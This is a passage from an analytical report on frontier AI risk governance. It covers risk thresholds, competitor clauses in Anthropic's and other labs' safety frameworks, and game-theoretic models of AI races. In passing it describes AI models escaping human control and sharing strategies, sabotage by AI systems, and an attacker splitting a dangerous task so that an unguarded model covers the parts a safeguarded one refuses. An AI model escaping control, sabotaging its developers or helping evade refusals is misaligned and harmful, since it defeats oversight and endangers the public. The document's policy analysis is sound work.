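In aviation, a regulator, rather than the manufacturers, sets the limit on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Because airlines count their flight-hours, the regulator can also estimate how many such failures the rule allows across all flights.

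AI has no comparable unit, and at present nobody could reliably tell a developer with a risk of 0.01% from one with a risk of 0.1%. Participants at the 2025 summit in France stressed how hard it would be to set risk thresholds for AI, according to an article on the OECD's website, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Because tests can measure capabilities more easily than risk, Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions.

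This is sensible for a single company, but capability thresholds are very hard to add up across companies. If ten companies each promise to act when a model could help a novice make a weapon, the promises contain no figure for the risk that remains after they act. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable", which companies can interpret very differently.

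A rough division of risk among companies might still be better than none. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats a developer's risk tolerance as a budget. The developer can accept more risk from one ability, such as coding, if it accepts less from others. A government could divide a national risk budget among companies in the same way and give larger shares to those whose models bring greater benefits. It would have to decide whose share shrinks when a newcomer arrives and reach an agreement with other governments, since a catastrophe caused abroad counts towards the same total. A company can't make these political choices alone.

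Even a strict limit on added risk can let total risk grow if companies measure it from a moving baseline. For example, a rule might allow a new model to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk from models already available. Once released, that model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so after ten releases the risk could be a full percentage point higher without anyone having broken the rule.

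Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several companies do, could let the industry's standards weaken over time. Meta's framework, as METR quotes it, considers whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under a literal reading of that test, a model might pass because a competitor's model already enables the same scenario. OpenAI avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

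### When the danger lies in a family of models

The example of ten developers assumes that each model either causes a catastrophe or doesn't. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, argues that a family of models can exceed a catastrophic threshold even when each model stays below it. In that case, dividing the limit correctly would still miss part of the risk, because no single model's share includes it.

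Kasirzadeh describes two ways this could happen. An attacker could combine models that testers had found safe individually. For instance, a powerful model that refuses dangerous requests might solve the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task, while a weaker model with no safeguards handles the parts the first would refuse. Automation could also spread through many areas of society until the combined effect is catastrophic, even though no single system poses a catastrophic threat.

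Kasirzadeh's main example is the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without the model. She objects that "directly" excludes important contributing causes, such as an arms race that new models set off.

The other half of the definition also creates a difficulty. Suppose two companies' models can each supply the step that an attacker lacks. If the attacker uses one, its developer can point out that the other would have worked as well. Removing either model alone would not have prevented the attack, so under a literal reading neither caused it. The definition therefore covers fewer catastrophes as a capability becomes more widespread.

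The Seoul wording is somewhat better because it says companies should consider the context in which they deploy a model. A careful company could include other developers' models in that context. But it would need to know what those models can do, and perhaps test them together with its own, and the pledge requires neither. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact, though she accepts that such simulations might transfer poorly to the real world and should not be the only safeguard. They would at least be a way to look for a danger that no test of a single model can find.

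### A bridge to law

Defenders of the pledges can reply that nobody meant them to control total risk for long. The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Computer Weekly reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said at the time of the Seoul summit that regulation would have to accompany the promises. Governments could obtain a pledge within months, and companies could try out methods that lawmakers might later adopt. On this view, the lack of a shared limit in 2024 was reasonable because no government yet knew how to write one.

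Some of what companies pledged voluntarily is now covered by law. Companies that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for violations, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. South Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, has had its own AI law in force since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

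In Washington, the earlier voluntary commitments have so far led to another pledge. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the Trump administration. They promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by a board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball describes the agreement as a stopgap while Congress remains deadlocked. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

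Some supporters do not see voluntary rules as temporary. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the agreement in many respects as a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. In December 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed another voluntary document, the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

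Where the pledges did become law, lawmakers mostly made companies' own frameworks more binding. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and to comply with the framework it publishes. This makes it harder for a company to abandon its promises quietly. But the company still sets the thresholds, and ten companies that obey the law can together create a risk that no legislature has approved.

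## A company policy that came to depend on rivals: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

California can hold a large developer to the safety framework it publishes, but the developer can still rewrite the framework. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since September 2023. The first version required the company to pause if its protections fell behind its models' abilities. Under the current version, its promises to delay a model depend on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic defends the change by pointing to total risk, as critics of scorecards do.

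### From a pause to a competitor clause

The 2023 policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic grouped protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model gained a certain ability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter level. When it published version 3, Anthropic (2026) said it had originally described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. If scaling progressed faster than the safety work, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

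Rivals hardly mattered in that version. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and only in consultation with governments. One example was a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes this as a precursor of the much broader exception in version 2.0, from October 2024.

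Under the broader exception, Anthropic could lower its own protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the danger. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. This is a competitor clause, which makes a company's protections depend on what its rivals do. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes eleven notable changes in version 2.0, and the clause is not among them.

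In May 2025, with the clause in force, Anthropic still applied the ASL-3 protections to its new model, Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, although it could not tell whether the model had definitely passed the ASL-3 threshold. The protections included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had amended the ASL-3 security standard to require protection against fewer kinds of insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users tricking the model, and that few employees could steal it. That may well be right, but when a company eases a standard just before applying it, outsiders have to take its reasons on trust.

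### Version 3 and the risk from everyone

Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, replaced most of this structure, a change Anthropic attributed to a combination of problems. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. That uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also expected to need some protections that no company could achieve alone. A RAND report on securing model weights describes its highest level, SL5, as "currently not possible".

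Anthropic could have kept the old rules by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose, so it changed its commitment instead. Earlier versions committed it to keeping absolute risk, meaning all the risk from its own models regardless of what other developers did, at an acceptable level. Anthropic now argues that the risk that matters to society is the total from all developers. It says that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

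Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone might be safer if all developers held back, but one developer can't make that happen by holding back alone. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
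|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| Ability to replace the scarce experts needed for novel weapons of these kinds | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level SL4 |
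| Widely trusted AI that could plausibly sabotage its developers or users | Report its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automation or dramatic acceleration of research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and test alignment systematically | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

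Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry but will not guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. Its specific goals are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap and are public targets, not firm commitments. Anthropic had reported meeting two of them by April 2026.

Under the industry column, developers in a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. The security each one needs therefore depends on which developers stay outside it, so a grader who examined only Anthropic's security could not tell whether it was sufficient.

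### Promises to delay, and when they apply

Three commitments in the current policy depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
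- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections and delay as needed.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless. It has no clear lead, and not all of its competitors have strong protections, so neither of its promises to delay applies. One careless company is enough to release Anthropic from both promises when, by its own argument, the danger is greatest. Missing information can have the same effect, because the promises apply only if Anthropic has strong or clear evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack enough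 evidence to tell which case applies.

A clear lead may also be rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Anthropic can still pause when none of the three commitments requires it. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 had dropped explicit references to pausing, but in the current version Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause in such cases. The company considers this a clarification of what was already true. The current wording leaves the decision to Anthropic, whereas the 2023 wording was meant to settle it in advance.

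Both promises to delay also depend on the term "highly capable", which covers only models that pass the threshold for automated AI research. A model passes if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grew ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

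In July 2026 Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough that the overall pace stays constant or falls. This distinction makes sense because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration, but it also means that AI could do a large share of the research before either promise took effect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed that threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged,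 though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or when it expected them, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a highly capable model is imminent.

### Explaining a decision to go ahead

If no promise to delay applies, Anthropic still has to explain its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each kind of threat, a report must assess the absolute risk that remains after protections. A further rule covers arguments from marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, such as the models already available. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own create a high risk across the industry, and partly justifies going ahead by its small contribution, the report must also cover:

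- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- the benefits of keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally, only the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy need to approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also explicitly approve it.

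These rules make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use a competitor as an excuse. They also require it to admit that a risk is significant even when its own contribution is limited, which most graders would welcome. But the policy sets no level of total risk at which the Board would have to refuse approval. Anthropic could publish an honest report that the industry's risk was high, obtain both approvals and continue.

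### How other companies compare themselves with rivals

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors. Besides Anthropic, they were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft and Amazon mentioned only the tools already available, which might include other companies' models. The other three gave competitors a clearer role:

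| Company and framework | What the company compares | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Whether another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable protections | OpenAI may adjust its own protections, if the overall risk does not meaningfully rise |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Whether public models with similar abilities have weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust the security it recommends |
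| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a catastrophic scenario could occur without Meta's particular model | The model stays below Meta's critical threshold if it could |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It had to confirm the facts rigorously, announce any change, share evidence for it, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but if every company adopted it, they could all still fall close to the level of the least careful one. If nine companies had protections rated 8 out of 10 and a tenth had protections rated 2, the nine could each drop to 3 and remain more protective than the tenth, while the average fell from 7.4 to 2.9. Only the requirement that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would stop them, and its effectiveness depends on how well companies can judge whether risk would rise.

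Meta built the comparison into its definition of danger, so it would not need to announce that it was lowering protections. For a model below the critical threshold, Meta also considered the model's benefits when deciding how to release it. Williams and colleagues point out that a Meta model released with lighter protections could prompt other companies to lower theirs.

Google DeepMind moved partly in the opposite direction. In its February 2025 framework, the company said its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September but still wrote that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry applies them.

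Comparison with others can also raise standards. European transport regulation commonly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Anthropic's commitment to match better protections when they are affordable works similarly. But Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

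### When lower protections would leave total risk unchanged

The argument for competitor clauses is that a second company's protections may not prevent an attack if the attacker can already get help from an equally capable model with no protections. Those protections still cost money and take time, and Williams and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for measures that make nobody safer. But a company has to establish three things before it can rely on this argument.

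The company must first determine that the rival's model has passed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic struggled to do this for its own Claude Opus 4, and outsiders often have only the rival's publications, which may be incomplete or exaggerate what the model can do. The company must then show that the rival's protections are weaker than its own. This is hard because rivals keep some protections secret and different methods may work equally well. Finally, the company must show that lowering its own protections would not meaningfully raise total risk, which requires deciding how large an increase counts as meaningful.

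If a company had an 80% chance of being right at each step, independently of the others, it would be right at all three only about half the time. The likely errors also favour relaxing protections, which saves the company money. A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's protections will find more reason to relax its own.

Even with perfect information about the rival, the third step depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues set out three conditions that would have to hold:

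- Attackers know about the unprotected model. The researchers consider this questionable, because they may simply use a better-known one.
- Attackers can easily switch to it. This is usually true but not always, since an open-weight model may be harder to set up than a commercial service.
- Attackers gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers think this is unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

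An example with invented numbers shows how much the first two conditions matter. Suppose that 100 groups want to misuse AI, and that one in ten would succeed with an unprotected model. Company A's model is unprotected, and B's is equally capable but well protected. If every group knows about A's model and can use it, about ten will succeed whatever B does. If only 70 groups would find A's model and switch to it, B's protections keep the expected number of successes at seven. Removing them raises it to ten, an increase of more than 40%, even though B's model is no more dangerous than one already available.

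Accidents are different because a model that gives harmful advice can hurt only the people who use it. If B has ten times as many users as A, lowering B's protections multiplies the number of exposed people by eleven. A's earlier release of an unprotected model does not reduce the risk to B's users.

The argument is weakest for loss of control. Williams and colleagues imagine two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, nearly double the risk from one model. Escaped models might also amplify each other's behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could make the danger greater than the sum of the two risks.

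This is awkward for version 3, because its promises to delay concern models that automate AI research, and a central worry about those models is losing control of them. Anthropic can't easily argue that a rival's existing model makes its own contribution to the risk negligible. It has to make the stronger claim that stopping would make the rival's model, or the world's response to it, more dangerous.

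Companies could also judge every case correctly and still end up with lower standards. This could happen quickly if one developer abandoned its protections and the others followed to avoid a commercial disadvantage, so that the least responsible company set the baseline for all. It could also happen slowly, through many small increases in risk that each seem reasonable, much as a rule on added risk allows the baseline to move. Williams and colleagues think both are plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total risk. Anthropic's Risk Reports could make a gradual increase at Anthropic easier to notice, but nobody is required to combine them with similar reports from its competitors.

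### Retreat or realism

Critics of version 3 include the AI Safety Index reviewer who thought it had undermined other companies' frameworks and Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI newsletter writer who calls it a broken promise. Mowshowitz's objection has force because a promise to pause is most useful when a company has strong reasons to keep going, and competition is a major one. If a company withdraws the promise because its competitors are moving fast, nobody could have relied on it in the conditions it was meant for.

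Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who had written about if-then commitments before he joined the company, defend the new version as more honest about what one company can achieve. Anthropic had always described the policy as open to revision. It also credits the earlier versions with pushing it to develop better classifiers and leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version.

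Companies also have reason to keep their rules flexible, because a rule written for one generation of AI may be bad for safety in the next. Anthropic originally had to repeat its full tests every three months, and found that this schedule led its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Moving to six months may have improved safety, even though it looked like a weaker commitment. But a promise to stop is different from a testing schedule, because it is meant to bind the company when it would rather continue.

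Much of the disagreement is about how strongly companies influence one another. Amodei (2026) describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which responsible practices spread between companies. When recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become more interested in it. He considers this effect very strong. If he is right, weaker commitments probably spread as well, which supports the reviewer's complaint.

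The dates are at least consistent with that. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, and the other five companies published frameworks that made some comparison to rivals or existing tools between February and April 2025. But the deadline for the Seoul pledge was also in February 2025, and all of these companies faced similar competition, so they may have reached the idea independently.

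The other major question is whether a company that pauses alone makes the world more dangerous. Amodei rejects a full halt because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He also acknowledges that a safety-minded company has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds up the field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some argue it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

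Anthropic has since tried a limited pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

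The delay gives both sides some support. Anthropic acted without a binding promise, as its defenders would expect. Its shares also rose about 7% when the market opened, as Nolan reported, which suggests that acting alone hurt the company less than the case for version 3 might imply. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the six-week delay was much shorter than the pause the 2023 policy could have required.

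Amodei also proposes that developers collectively wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one, while Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

### What a grader can and cannot judge

Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that Anthropic's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's carry an independent 10% risk. The total risk is then 10.9%. If Anthropic stopped altogether, only the rival's risk would remain. Stopping would therefore make the world safer unless it raised the rival's risk by more than 0.9 percentage points, perhaps through lost safety research or weaker pressure for regulation.

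Anthropic's supporters and critics can therefore agree about everything the company has done but disagree about whether it reduced total risk. A reviewer may lower Anthropic's grade for giving up a commitment, while the company defends the same decision as better for everyone. The grade can't show whether the decision reduced total risk, because that depends on how the rival and governments would have behaved if Anthropic had stopped. Neither the reviewer nor Anthropic can observe this, and Anthropic has a large commercial interest in believing it should continue.

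A grader might still reasonably hold a company responsible for protections it could have afforded. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold each liable. A low grade could similarly express a judgement about an AI company's responsibility, but a separate estimate would have to show whether the company's decision had raised or lowered total risk.

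Graders can also check whether a company says openly that it relies on its rivals' conduct and gives its evidence, but competition limits even this check. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's risk report but could not publish the material Anthropic had redacted, which included forecasts for future models. Zinner reported that Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

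## Competition: a model in which careful teams still produce disaster

Whether Anthropic would make the world safer by stopping depends largely on how its rivals would respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of such responses, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Every team understands the risk and wants to avoid a disaster, but the teams can still end up taking far fewer precautions than they would all prefer. The danger usually grows with the number of teams.

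### The rules of the race

There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level s. The AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

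A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, so cutting safety rarely changes who wins, whereas even a slight cut can decide the race when μ is small.

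### Why every team cuts corners

In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then in identical positions, so suppose they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, there are two effects:

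- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning at safety level s is worth s, while losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning adds se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.

If the gain is larger, teams cut their safety, and if the loss is larger, they raise it. They have no reason to change when se/μ = 1/n, which gives

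s = μ/(ne)

Safety can't exceed 1, so teams choose total safety whenever μ is at least ne. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its choice alone, and it agrees with the formula in the paper. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the results are:

| Teams | Safety level of every team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% |
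| 6 | 0.33 | 67% |

All the teams in a race would prefer more safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which applies the model to a proposal for sharing extremely large AI profits, gives a formula for each team's expected gain. With five teams, each expects 0.24 in equilibrium but would expect 0.60 if they all chose total safety. If only four chose total safety, the fifth could lower its safety to 0.85, raise its chance of winning from 20% to 35%, and expect about 0.62. The others would then have reason to cut their own precautions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through small cuts like these, each made in response to the last.

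Five equally careful teams would all earn the same grade, so ranking them would not identify a culprit. A grader who could measure s exactly could still work out the chance of disaster, which in this model is 1 − s, and the grades would fall as more teams joined. But suppose one of the five moves to total safety while the others stay at 0.4. It would then win only 0.2% of the time, so the chance of disaster would fall only from 60% to 59.9%. That team would earn a perfect grade but make almost no difference unless its rivals also changed what they do.

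### What the teams know, and how much they mind losing

Giving the teams more information makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise. With two teams and the same μ and e as before, a team with capability 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while one with capability 0.3 chooses 0.2.

If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but the size of its lead, Δ, determines how careful it can be. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e, or to 1 if its lead is at least e.

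| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The last case also shows how a company can raise total risk without building anything dangerous. With e = 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If a new team arrives halfway between the top two, the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4, and the chance of disaster triples to 60%. The newcomer still loses the race. A grader looking for the careless company would mark down the leader, although it lowered its safety level only because the newcomer arrived.

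Scorecards generally reward openness, but in this model knowledge of capabilities increases the risk. This is a reason to distinguish openness about capabilities from openness about precautions. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can damage the trust that teams would need to reach an agreement.

Enmity has a large effect too. If five teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's, the chance of disaster is zero at e = 0.2, 60% at e = 0.5 and 80% at e = 1. Building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects could reduce enmity, and a rivalry between states could raise it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind another country seemed unacceptable.

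Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capabilities and skill matters a great deal, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams, compared with 4.7% with two. This happens only in races where cutting corners gains a team little, and the danger in those races is already low.

### Dilemmas and coordination problems

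The model has one winner and one decision, whereas AI companies release one system after another and can respond to each other. The Anh Han and colleagues introduced a race with many rounds in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), describes how the teams also earn income during the race, shared in proportion to their speed.

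A simplified version of this game, without the income or the cost of safety, shows why the type of race matters. Two careful teams finish together and split a prize of 1. A careless team beats a careful one, which gets nothing, and two careless teams tie. A careless team also risks a disaster that destroys its winnings. The table shows what a team can expect:

| The team's choice | If its rival is careful | If its rival is careless |
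|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.50 | 0 |
| Careless, with a 40% risk of disaster | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Careless, with a 60% risk of disaster | 0.40 | 0.20 |

At a 40% risk, the teams face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by being careless whatever its rival does, even though two careless teams do worse than two careful ones. At 60%, they face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching its rival, so two careful teams have no reason to change. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in 2019 that some AI races may resemble a coordination game, with each company willing to slow down if the others did. Such companies need reliable evidence about each other, whereas companies in a prisoner's dilemma need someone to change the payoffs.

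In a coordination game, fear alone can start a race. A team that wrongly believes its rival is careless will become careless too, which gives the rival a good reason to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, on how the rhetoric of a race may undermine cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well.

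Customers and courts can change the payoffs. Suppose a team in the original five-team race also pays a penalty worth half the prize if it causes a disaster. By the earlier calculation, this raises the safety level from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. A penalty of one and a half times the prize would remove the risk entirely. This is a strong reason to take liability seriously for accidents that a company could survive and pay for. Liability works less well for catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst ones there might be no court to make it pay.

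### How people behaved in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested a version of Han's game on 338 people matched in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and receive a higher immediate payoff. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

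The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a player's general attitude to risk would help explain unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%.

The clearest of the other patterns was that players responded to their rivals. In the fullest version of the analysis, a player's odds of choosing unsafely were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but this result was less stable and was statistically significant at the usual level only when the researchers took players' first choices into account.

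The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. Players also couldn't cause disasters that hurt their rivals, only setbacks for themselves. Every participant faced one rival under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether adding competitors makes people less careful. It does give some support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, even among people who aren't especially fond of taking risks.

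Formal models of races between countries have led to related conclusions. Fernández Domingos and Han mention two, in which the political scientist Robert Trager and his co-authors analyse how uncertainty, information and rivalry can encourage risky deployment or too little investment in safety.

### More safety work or less speed

A company can respond to danger by spending more on safety or by advancing more slowly, and scorecards mostly reward the first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares the two in a model of companies passing through a takeoff. The takeoff runs from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power between customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. A catastrophe at one company destroys every company's stake, but each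 company counts only its own share of the extra danger its speed creates. Arriving first also improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize.

| Three companies in Gan's main example | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| They race and spend 5% of their computing power on safety | 75% |
| They race and all spend 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| They follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to capability research | 4.1% |

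If all three companies increased their safety research fivefold, they would deserve a much better grade but still face a risk thirteen times as high as under the common rule. The rule works mainly by giving the companies more time. The takeoff lasts 69 months instead of 18, so they learn more about safety before they reach the most dangerous models. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down by less, and most of the benefit is lost.

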